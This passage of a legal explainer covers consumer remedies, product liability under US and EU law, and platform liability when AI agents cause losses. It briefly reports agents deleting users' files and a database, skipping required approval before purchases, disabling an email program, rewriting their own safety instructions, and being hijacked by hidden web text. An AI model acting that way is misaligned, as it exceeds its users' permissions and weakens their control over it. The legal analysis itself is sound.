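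In the UK, section 46 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 could cover Ana's photographs. If digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content because the trader did not use reasonable care and skill, the trader must repair the damage or compensate the consumer. The trader could object that a hosted agent is a service rather than digital content.

### Unfair practices and the right to cancel

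The EU's 2005 directive bans misleading and aggressive practices, and the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the directive applies to traders outside the EU that target consumers there. The directive's blacklist includes search results that hide payments for a higher ranking, which would cover some cases of agents steering users. Since 2022, national laws have had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to compensation, a price reduction or contract termination.

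The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can itself decide that a company has broken the equivalent British rules, fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover and order redress for consumers. Under its 2026 guidance on AI agents, businesses are as responsible for what an agent tells customers or does to them as they would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. The guidance mainly helps people misled by a shop's agent, and has less on cases where a user's own agent misread her request.

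For an unwanted purchase, the most useful European right is the right to cancel, which does not depend on fault. A consumer who buys online can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason, according to BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026). For goods, the period starts on delivery. The seller must refund the price and standard delivery within 14 days of cancellation, though it can wait for the goods. The consumer usually pays to return them. Since June 2026, online sellers have also had to provide a withdrawal function on their sites. UK law gives the same 14 days.

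The right to withdraw from a purchase has exceptions that matter a good deal for agents. It does not cover hotel rooms, car rental or event tickets booked for particular dates, made-to-order goods, or digital content that the consumer has agreed to receive at once. Passenger transport, including flights, falls outside the right altogether.

One protection that does cover flights requires an online seller to make sure the consumer explicitly acknowledges that she is taking on an obligation to pay, normally through a clearly labeled button. If the seller doesn't, the contract does not bind her. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, finds it unresolved whether an agent can make that acknowledgment for the consumer. A user could argue that she never acknowledged anything, and the airline would reply that its button was properly labeled and that it had no way of knowing who clicked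 it.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a regulation that would replace the 2005 directive and add rules on agents. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, explains the main provision, Article 26. On first use, the consumer would have to choose among three settings:

- The agent asks for confirmation of every contract.
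- The agent asks only for contracts that meet criteria she sets, such as a maximum price.
- The agent never asks.

The user could change the setting at any time. Whatever setting she chose, the agent would have to disclose any payment its provider receives for proposing a contract, or any conflict of interest with the merchant, and get her confirmation. An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy without asking her, while one funded by commissions would need her confirmation each time. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of a $450 purchase that earns the provider a commission. This rule would handle that case much better than a lawsuit over hidden instructions.

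Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal as a whole leaves users with too much responsibility. Article 26 is open to that criticism because someone who hurriedly picks the third setting on the first day will find it harder to complain about a bad purchase later, even though Legal 500 notes that they would keep their consumer rights. The article does not cover financial services, and according to Chargeflow it leaves the validity of the agent's contracts to national law, a question Busch had asked lawmakers to settle.

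According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), any breach of the proposed rules would automatically count as an unfair practice, and the European Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply only 12 months after it enters into force, so they cannot help anyone with a loss today.

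### What Ana could obtain

Ana's quickest remedy for the $1,450 flight in Case 1 is a US federal rule on airline bookings. If a customer books directly with an airline at least seven days before departure, the airline must either hold the fare for 24 hours without payment or allow cancellation within 24 hours for a full refund. Most large American airlines allow the cancellation. Ana needs no reason to cancel, and a refund to a credit card should take no more than seven business days. If she doesn't notice the purchase until the third day, she has lost this right. The EU's 14-day right to cancel online purchases would cover a $1,450 coat but not a flight.

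To win against the developer, the user needs to show that it made a false claim or that the agent's design was unfair. An advertisement saying that the agent never exceeds a price limit would be strong evidence, and she should save a dated copy. She could then recover the sums in the table, less anything the airline refunds. A settlement might follow the notice letter within one or two months, a small claims hearing might take several months, and a contested lawsuit could take years.

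To recover her $3,000 transfer in Case 2 or her $600 recovery bill in Case 3 under these statutes, she must prove a misleading claim or an unfair design. In New Jersey, a successful claim would triple her damages to $9,000 and $1,800. The economic loss rule, which defeats most of her negligence claims, usually does not block these statutory claims. Even without that proof, a British user could try section 46 for the photographs if the developer was careless.

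A user harmed by their own AI agent should report the loss to the FTC and their state's attorney general, which is free, but shouldn't wait for either to pay them. The FTC sued Amazon over Prime in June 2023, and the first refunds, of at most $51 each, went out in November 2025.

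## Product liability

Strict product liability makes a seller pay for the harm a defective product causes, even if the seller took all reasonable care. A user whose agent deletes files or orders the wrong medicine may therefore have a claim without proving carelessness or a false advertisement. But American courts disagree on whether software is a product. In the European Union, a new directive makes it one from December 9, 2026. Neither American nor European law generally extends strict liability to money that an agent merely misspends.

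### The three defects

In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court held a toolmaker liable to a man hit by a piece of wood that flew out of his power tool. The court reasoned that companies that sell defective products should pay for the resulting injuries, because the people injured cannot protect themselves. Most states adopted some form of the rule. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

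The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) recognizes three defects:

- A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. A bottle with a hairline crack is an example.
- It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving that design out made the product not reasonably safe.
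- It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe.

The tests for defective design and warnings resemble negligence, but they apply to the product, so the user doesn't need evidence of how the company's staff behaved. California law is more favorable to users. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a user can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or she can show that the design caused her harm, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

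Most agent failures will count as design defects. In a case over Operator's unapproved egg purchase, a court would be more likely to ask whether OpenAI should have built an approval step that the model could not skip than to find a manufacturing defect. A manufacturing defect normally affects only some units of a product, whereas every Operator user had the same software and could have had the same problem. A lawyer might still argue that the purchase was a manufacturing defect because OpenAI intended the agent to ask first. The user would then not have to propose a safer design.

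Developers already warn users that agents make mistakes, so claims of inadequate warning will often fail. But under the *Restatement*'s comments, a company that can reasonably design a risk out of its product must do so, not just warn about it. Warning that an agent may delete the wrong files is therefore a weak defense if the product lacks a trash folder. It is a stronger defense when no design can remove the risk, such as the risk that the agent will misread an ambiguous request.

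### The American dispute over software

American courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Part of the reason is the *Restatement*'s definition of a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption" (quoted in *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang, 2026). Other items count if their distribution and use are sufficiently similar to those of tangible property.

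Older cases are mixed on whether software counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product. The court suggested in passing that the answer might differ for software that fails to produce the result it was designed for. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that a tool for estimating the risk of releasing a defendant before trial was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it was neither tangible nor commercially distributed.

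The leading ruling on AI came from a trial court in Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports her allegation that a chatbot on the Character.AI app, modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character, had encouraged him. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) write that the defendants argued the app was a service, relying on the prevailing theory that software is not a product.

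The court let the strict liability claims go ahead only in part. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explains that the app is a product where the alleged defect lies in its design, but not where the complaint is about ideas or expressions within the app. A missing age check would count as a design issue, while the content of a particular message, taken alone, would not.

In January 2026, before any trial, the parties agreed to settle. The court dismissed the lawsuit and gave them 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. According to McGuireWoods, Character.AI agreed to settle several other suits that month, which left the wider legal questions open. The ruling decided only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a claim, and it binds no other court.

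Other cases are moving the same way. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats *Garcia* as extending to AI the approach courts had taken in social media addiction lawsuits, which looks at how a feature works and who designed it. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself sued OpenAI in San Francisco, claiming strict liability for defective design and inadequate warnings. Seven more suits against the company followed that November. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, a California jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive features. That verdict rested on negligence, and the article was still arguing that California should treat platform features as products.

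### From injuries to lost money and data

The distinction in *Garcia* between design and expression suits claims about agents. When an agent erases a folder, the alleged defect is that the software could run an irreversible command without a check, which is a matter of design rather than expression. A developer would also find it harder to claim speech protection for a deletion than for a chatbot's message.

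A company can still argue that a hosted agent is a service rather than a product, because the agent works for one person at a time on the company's computers. The user's best reply is that the company supplies the same software to millions of people and writes none of it for her. She may also have to argue that the agent is a service, because that helps her under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act. American procedure lets her plead both positions.

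The chatbot cases give little help to a user who lost money or files. They all involve death or psychological injury, for which courts readily award compensation, and none decided whether a digital photograph is property. Even if a court accepts software as a product, strict liability generally covers only injury and damage to property other than the product itself, so the economic loss rule still bars most claims for misspent money. A user who took the wrong medicine because her agent ordered it would have a case much closer to *Garcia* than any of Ana's three.

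### A design-defect argument for a deleted folder

In a design case, the user proposes a specific alternative and shows that it would have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. In the negligence example above, an agent occasionally deleted files worth $600, an average loss of 6 cents per tidying task. The table compares three alternatives, assuming that a user's time is worth $18 an hour, that users take ten seconds to read a confirmation screen and catch half of all mistakes there, and that storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month.

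| Alternative design | Added cost per task | Average loss avoided per task |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm at the start of every tidying task | 5 cents | 3 cents |
| Confirm only before permanently erasing more than 100 files, which happens in one task out of 20 | 0.25 cents | 3 cents |
| Keep erased files, 1 gigabyte on average, in a trash folder for 30 days, in which time users notice 95% of mistakes | 2 cents | 5.7 cents |

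On these invented figures, constant confirmation isn't worth its cost, but the other two designs are. The second row assumes that nearly all the expensive mistakes involve large deletions. A real case would need the developer's own error rates, which is one reason the records matter. The $600 also leaves out what family photographs are worth to their owner, so the case for a safeguard is stronger than this calculation shows.

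A trash folder is an especially good alternative design to plead because desktop computers have had one for decades. A developer could make the harness replace commands that erase files, like the one that removed the Davidov family's photographs, with commands that move the files to the trash. This would work even when the model made a mistake, so it is more reliable than training the model to be careful.

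The developer can respond that moving files to a trash folder does not free up space on a full disk, and that some users may want files deleted immediately for privacy. Its most important argument is that an agent with command-line access can delete files in many ways, and blocking all of them would make it less useful to programmers.

That last answer is persuasive for a coding tool but much weaker for a product that tidies photographs, which needs only a few file operations. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents unrestricted command-line access and placed no limits on their tools. One agent that had no tool for deleting an email disabled its entire email program while trying to protect a secret. A narrow delete function would have been safer, because the agent would not have needed such a drastic substitute.

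The main difficulty is the cost of proof, because plaintiffs in design cases usually need an expert, who can cost many times $600. The argument is more practical in a group lawsuit, in small claims court, where procedure is informal, or in a state such as California, where the company may have to justify its design.

### Component makers and changed models

Under section 5 of the same *Restatement*, a company that supplies a component is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating a sound component into a product and the integration made the product defective. Otherwise, the maker of a sound switch is not liable for harm caused by a badly designed machine that contains it.

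If a model is a component, this rule separates the model provider's liability from the harness developer's fairly well. Suppose a provider sells access to a model that follows instructions reliably, and a harness developer lets it erase every folder without confirmation. The harness developer designed the defective product. Hundreds of other developers use the provider's model safely, and the provider normally has no duty to review each buyer's design. If the model often ignores a clear "do not delete" instruction, however, it may be defective, and the user could sue both companies.

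A model provider is more exposed to liability if it helps build the agent. In *Garcia*, the court also let a claim proceed against Google as a component maker, because the complaint plausibly alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. A model provider that writes the developer's standing instructions or tunes the model for one particular agent could face the same theory. Publishing general documentation would probably not be enough.

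A harness developer can also make a sound model unsafe. It might retrain the model and weaken its refusals, remove a safety setting, or let the harness drop the user's limits from a long conversation, as Yue believes happened with her emails. Strict liability traditionally requires that the product reach the user without substantial change, so the model provider can defend itself by proving that the change caused the harm. This defense will be difficult if the provider foresaw the change and could easily have guarded against it. The harness developer is responsible for the finished agent, including any defective model it chose.

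A user who runs OpenClaw on her own computer may have made the harmful change herself. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, the agents could also edit their own operating instructions. If such an agent deletes its rule against erasing files, neither the user nor the model provider made that change. She would have to argue that software that can rewrite its own safety rules is badly designed, and there may be no company to sue.

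### Bills in Congress and the states

The AI LEAD Act would settle the American dispute by classifying AI systems as products. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. It would let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings or breach of an express warranty. Its definition of harm includes financial injury as well as injury to people and property. A company that deploys someone else's system would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system. Developers could not use their terms to waive users' rights.

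The financial-injury provision would matter most to users of shopping agents, because it could let them bring a product liability claim over an unwanted purchase. They would still have to prove a defect. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

State measures mostly address other problems. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, lets injured people sue, but it covers chatbots that offer social companionship and excludes many productivity tools. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, which did not pass that year, would have made developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for certain harm to people who were not using the model. It would not have covered Ana, who chose to use her agent, but it might have covered someone like Davidov's wife.

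### What the new European directive covers

American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) defines it as one, whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or is sold as a subscription. Liability does not depend on fault. The directive excludes information as such, like the content of an e-book, so a bad answer from a chatbot may raise a dispute much like the one over expression in *Garcia*. The exclusion should not affect an agent that deletes files, because the agent is acting, not just providing information.

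Directive (EU) 2024/2853 originally covered products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published in May, changed this to after December 8, so the new rules also cover products placed on the market on December 9. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software and excluded the first €500 of property damage.

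The date is hard to apply to agents that companies update every few weeks. An update after the deadline brings an older product within the new rules only if it substantially modifies the product, so Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) is slightly too broad in saying that any substantial modification or update may do so. A change is substantial if it meets the threshold in product safety rules. If those rules set no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create or increase a danger. An update that lets an old chatbot delete files for the first time would probably qualify, while one that makes it faster would not. Changes from an AI system's continuous learning can also count.

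The kinds of damage the directive compensates form a closed list:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes.

The third item makes this law much more useful than American law to someone whose agent erased her files. The European Parliament and Council give the example of files deleted from a hard drive and include the cost of recovering them in the damage that can be compensated. An owner who can restore the files free from a backup does not automatically have a financial loss. Davidov restored his wife's photographs through an iCloud feature, so he might have received no compensation for them.

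The directive excludes professional data more strictly than professional property. It covers a laptop used for both work and family, but it excludes any data that the owner uses for work, even partly. It would not cover the business database that Replit's agent deleted. If a freelancer's agent erased a folder of holiday pictures and client invoices, she would have to separate the pictures from the invoices in her claim, and a picture she had also used to advertise her business might not be covered.

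The list leaves out purely financial loss, leaks of private data and discrimination, though people can still claim for them under other laws. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that this gap includes the agent-caused losses that banks have been telling customers they must bear. A harder case is an agent that deletes the file holding the only key to its owner's cryptocurrency. The directive covers all material losses that result from destroyed data, so the owner could argue that it covers the value of the inaccessible coins. A court might accept that, even though the directive would impose no liability if the agent had spent the coins instead.

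### Who answers under the directive

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else develop it, or puts their own name or trademark on it. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is therefore a manufacturer even if it rented the model and bought the other components. Providers of AI systems, as defined in the EU's AI Act, are also manufacturers. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian developer's account of the new rules, Januschewsky (2026) expects that someone who adapts an open-source project and supplies it to customers will become its manufacturer, but that someone who only uses AI internally will not.

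The model is a component, a term that covers intangible items built into a product or connected to it. Under the directive's articles, reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, the harness developer is liable for harm from a defective model that it integrated into the agent. The model provider is also liable if its defective model made the agent defective, and the user can claim the whole loss from either company. The provider is not liable if it proves that the agent's design, or the harness developer's instructions to the provider, caused the defect. This resembles the American rule, but the directive puts the burden of proof on the provider.

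Most large agent developers are American, but a user can also claim against the company that imported the product into the EU or the manufacturer's authorized representative there. If she can identify none of them, she can ask the distributor, which becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month. The same rule applies to some online platforms if they presented the product as their own or as sold under their control.

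Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Publishing code on an open repository does not by itself count as commercial, but charging for the software does. So does collecting personal data for purposes beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that builds a free component into a paid agent is liable for that component's defects, while the volunteers who wrote it are not. Someone who installs a free agent may still have a claim against the provider of the commercial model she connects to it, if that model is defective.

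### Proof and defenses

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's presentation, foreseeable uses, cybersecurity and ability to keep learning. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for harm that behavior causes, so the unpredictability of a model is a poor defense. Instructions that list everything that could go wrong do not make an unsafe product safe.

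The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The company may have to compile new documents, such as a readable account of the agent's actions. She can get this disclosure only in court proceedings, and the company can ask for her records too. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so if she sues only the harness developer, national law determines whether she can get the model provider's logs.

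A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

The lawmakers' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. An agent that erases a folder it was never asked to touch seems comparable, but the case is less clear if the agent misunderstood an instruction to "tidy". If the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court must also presume causation. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut every presumption.

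A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its hands. That defense fails if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a security update within the manufacturer's control. The developer of a hosted agent nearly always has that control. A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This would be difficult when an agent follows instructions hidden on a web page, because security researchers and developers have described that weakness for years.

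An attacker's involvement does not reduce the company's liability to the user. If hidden text makes an agent with a security defect erase a user's photographs, the company must compensate her in full unless she was partly at fault. Neglecting to install a security update, for example, can reduce the award. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the responsible company. Her right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

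The directive bars contracts and national laws from limiting or excluding liability to the injured person, so the $100 and $200 caps in developers' terms would have no effect on a claim under it. A harness developer and a small software supplier can agree that the supplier will not reimburse the developer, but the user can still claim from either.

### National laws on the eve of the deadline

A directive takes effect mainly through national legislation, and many governments are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their legislation. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

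Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky reports that the German parliament passed the new act on October 8 and the government promulgated it on October 27. Austria consulted on a draft until November 12, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4.

In a country that misses the deadline, an injured user usually can't enforce the directive against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. That might let them treat software as a product, but it would not necessarily let them ignore a clear €500 threshold. The user might later have a claim against the state for not implementing the directive on time, though few people would pursue one for a $600 loss.

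Countries can adopt stricter or looser rules only where the directive allows it. Finland, for example, will keep denying companies the defense that science could not have revealed the defect. Reed Smith also notes that Finland and Sweden propose milder wording for the "excessive difficulties" a claimant must face, which may conflict with the directive. Compensation for distress also varies by country.

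The EU withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made ordinary fault-based claims over AI easier to prove. Such claims can cover financial loss where national law allows it, so the proposal could have helped users the product rules don't cover. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) includes an interview with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in late October that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

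### Ana's photographs and her flight

If Ana in Case 3 lives in California, she would plead that the agent was a product and that its power to erase files permanently, with no trash folder, was a design defect. She would compare this design with the cheap alternative and ask the court to make the developer justify its choice. As with negligence, the weakest part of her claim is the damage, because a court may not treat her photographs as property.

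The developer could still rely on its terms, because the *Restatement* stops sellers from using disclaimers against claims for personal injury but not against claims for property damage. Ana would have to challenge the liability cap under contract law.

Suppose that Ana lives in Germany and that the agent first reached the EU market in January 2027. Her photographs are private data, so the directive expressly lists their loss as damage, and the developer's cap does not apply. She would give the court her instruction, the list of deleted files and the recovery invoice, and ask it to order disclosure of the log. If the log shows that the agent erased a folder she had not mentioned, she can argue that this was an obvious malfunction. If the court agreed, she would not need an expert's report on the model.

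The developer's best defense would be that "tidy my storage" invited the agent to delete things, but few people would expect tidying to destroy the only copies of family photographs, and the developer could foresee that users would give such short instructions. Ana should recover the $600 unless the developer rebuts the presumption or proves that she was partly at fault. She would probably receive nothing for her distress, since German law generally limits such compensation to personal injury and a few similar harms. If she had found free copies in a backup, she would have no bill to claim.

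Ana's product liability claim for the $1,450 flight in Case 1 fails in both the United States and the EU, however badly the agent malfunctioned. In the United States, the economic loss rule blocks this claim, as it does her negligence claim. In the EU, the price of an unwanted ticket is a purely financial loss, which is not on the directive's list of compensable damage. She cannot claim for corrupted data either, because the booking data is accurate.

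## Websites, shops and attackers

The shop or website where an agent acted usually owes the user nothing for a mistake the agent made by itself. It may owe something if its own pages misled the agent, if it learned of the mistake in time to stop the sale, or if it ignored warnings that an attacker was using its pages. Liability depends heavily on who wrote the words the agent acted on, because American law broadly protects sites from liability for what other people post.

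### A company's own chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for an AI system on its website involved a human customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after his trip, but Air Canada refused because its policy excluded such requests.

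British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

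The ruling is narrow. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and Air Canada filed little evidence, omitting the part of its tariff it relied on. The chatbot only gave information, and Moffatt personally read it and chose to buy. The ruling would help a user misinformed by a shop's own assistant, but not one whose agent misread an accurate page.

### Pages that mislead agents

A shop could show people one thing and agents another. For example, an airline's page might display "non-refundable" to human visitors while its code, which many agents read, describes the same ticket as changeable. Under American contract law, a buyer can cancel a contract if the seller's false statement led them to agree to it. This applies even to an innocent misstatement, if it was important enough. If the seller lied, the buyer can also claim damages for fraud, and the economic loss rule often does not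 bar that claim.

The shop will object that it deceived nobody, because no human read the false statement. But in English criminal law, under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation to a system designed to respond to communications, whether or not a human is involved. American common law has no equally clear rule, but the user has a good argument that because the shop treats the agent's order as hers, it should also have to treat its statements to the agent as statements to her.

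A page can also steer agents without any false statement, for example by putting the most expensive option where agents tend to click. Deception claims suit this tactic poorly because a person looking at the page might not be misled. An unfairness claim is more promising because the user can hardly avoid a trick that only her software encounters. The EU's Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but only on online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, so the ban doesn't cover a shop that sells only its own goods.

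Either claim needs a record of what the agent received. The page the user opens the next day may be the version the site shows to humans, so the screenshots and page text in the agent's log are better evidence.

### Shops that notice a mistake

A shop that had reason to know of a mistake when it accepted an order may lose the contract under the law of mistake. More often, the shop finds out only when the user complains soon afterwards. Learning of the mistake then doesn't undo the contract, but early notice can still save the user most of the price.

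Many online shops' terms treat an order as an offer that the shop accepts only when it ships the goods. Until then, the user can withdraw the offer and ask for her money back. If the contract already exists, she can still refuse the goods before the shop sends them, but she is then in breach. Under section 2-718 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a shop that withholds the goods because of her breach can keep 20% of the price or $500, whichever is less, unless the contract sets a reasonable figure or the shop proves a larger loss. On a $1,450 coat, the shop could keep $290 and would have to return $1,160.

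A seller can lose profit on a cancelled order even if it resells the goods for the full price. In *Neri v. Retail Marine* (1972), a couple cancelled an order for a boat, and the dealer sold it to someone else at the same price. New York's highest court still let the dealer recover its lost profit, because it could have sold two boats if the couple hadn't cancelled. The couple got back only $997 of their $4,250 deposit. A shop with plenty of identical coats could make the same argument.

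These rules cover goods, not flights or hotel rooms. Once the shop has delivered what the agent ordered, American law generally leaves returns to the shop's own policy. Learning afterward that the buyer regrets the order does not make it fraud for the shop to keep the money. The shop still has a reason to accept a return, since a chargeback can cost it more.

### Hidden text on other people's sites

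An attacker can plant instructions for agents in a review, comment or advertisement on an honest site. If an agent follows them, its user might sue the site for negligence, claiming that it should have found or removed the text. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually defeats this claim, because a site may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.

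Courts have applied section 230 to much more than opinions. In *Green v. America Online* (2003), a chat-room user allegedly sent another member a program that froze his computer. A federal appeals court held that the program was "information", so America Online was not liable for failing to stop it. Text that hijacks an agent seems even easier to classify as information. A site may be protected even if it has been told about the text. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), another appeals court held that section 230 protected the company even after a victim complained about false posts.

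The protection has limits:

- It does not cover a site that wrote the hidden text or helped to create it. Such a site is the attacker, or the attacker's partner.
- It may not cover text that a hacker inserted by breaking into the site. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a federal appeals court limited the protection to material that a reasonable provider would think someone had supplied for publication.
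- It does not always cover a failure to warn. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a model said that a networking site knew two men were using it to lure victims and had not warned her. The same appeals court let her claim proceed because it did not require the site to remove anything.

Even if section 230 does not protect the site owner, the user still has to prove that the owner owed her a duty of care, which is difficult for a casual visitor. The economic loss rule may also bar a claim for stolen money.

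Notice matters more under the EU's Digital Services Act. A company that stores other people's content is not liable for illegal material it does not know about. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must quickly remove the material or block access to it. It has no general duty to search for such material, but it must provide a way to report it, and a sufficiently precise report counts as knowledge. Text that tricks an agent into stealing money should qualify as illegal content.

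If Ana reports the hidden text after losing her $3,000, her report comes too late to support her own claim, though it protects later visitors. She would need evidence that someone else, perhaps a security researcher or another victim, had reported it earlier. Even then, a site that loses its protection is liable only if national law gives Ana a claim. She can also seek compensation if the site broke one of its duties under the Act, such as the duty to provide a reporting system.

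### Marketplaces for add-ons

An add-on is software or a set of instructions that gives an agent a new ability, such as booking restaurants. The agent may use it with all the access the user has already granted, so a harmful add-on can reach the user's files and accounts. The add-on's author is liable for the damage but may be anonymous, in which case the user's next option is to sue the marketplace that distributed it.

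American courts distinguish a marketplace's failure to screen from its promises about screening. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), people who had lost cryptocurrency through a fake wallet app sued Apple for allowing it into the App Store. A federal appeals court held that section 230 barred the claims over Apple's decision to admit the app. Section 230 did not bar the consumer protection claims based on Apple's own statements about the store's safety, but those claims failed because the complaint lacked detail. A user harmed by an add-on may therefore have a better claim if the marketplace made a statement such as "we check every add-on."

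A marketplace that recommends a harmful add-on may also be more exposed to liability than one that merely lists it. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a 10-year-old girl who died after attempting a "blackout challenge" from a video that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. A federal appeals court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, which section 230 does not protect. Another appeals court took a different view of Facebook's algorithm in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), so the result may depend on where the user sues.

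Product liability is another possibility. A California appeals court held in *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020) that Amazon could be strictly liable for an exploding laptop battery that another company sold through its marketplace. The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), where a toddler had swallowed a remote control's battery. A user relying on *Bolger* would still face disputes in American law over whether software is a product and whether deleted files are property.

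In the EU, a marketplace loses its hosting protection against consumer law claims if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, supplied the item. An agent developer that puts third-party add-ons in its own store under its own brand could lose this protection. Larger marketplaces must collect the names, addresses and payment details of traders who sell to consumers, which could help a victim find an add-on's author, unless the author gives the add-on away and is not a trader.

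### Amazon v. Perplexity

Some sites try to avoid these disputes by keeping agents out. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is the main test of whether they can. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop inside a user's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant.

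Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon argued that trespassing with code was as unlawful as trespassing with a lockpick, and Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a temporary injunction. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The appeals court paused her order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

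When the appeals court lifted the order in August, it relied on how Comet works. Cooley explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court held that a program is not a person, so the user was the one who had accessed Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026) writes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

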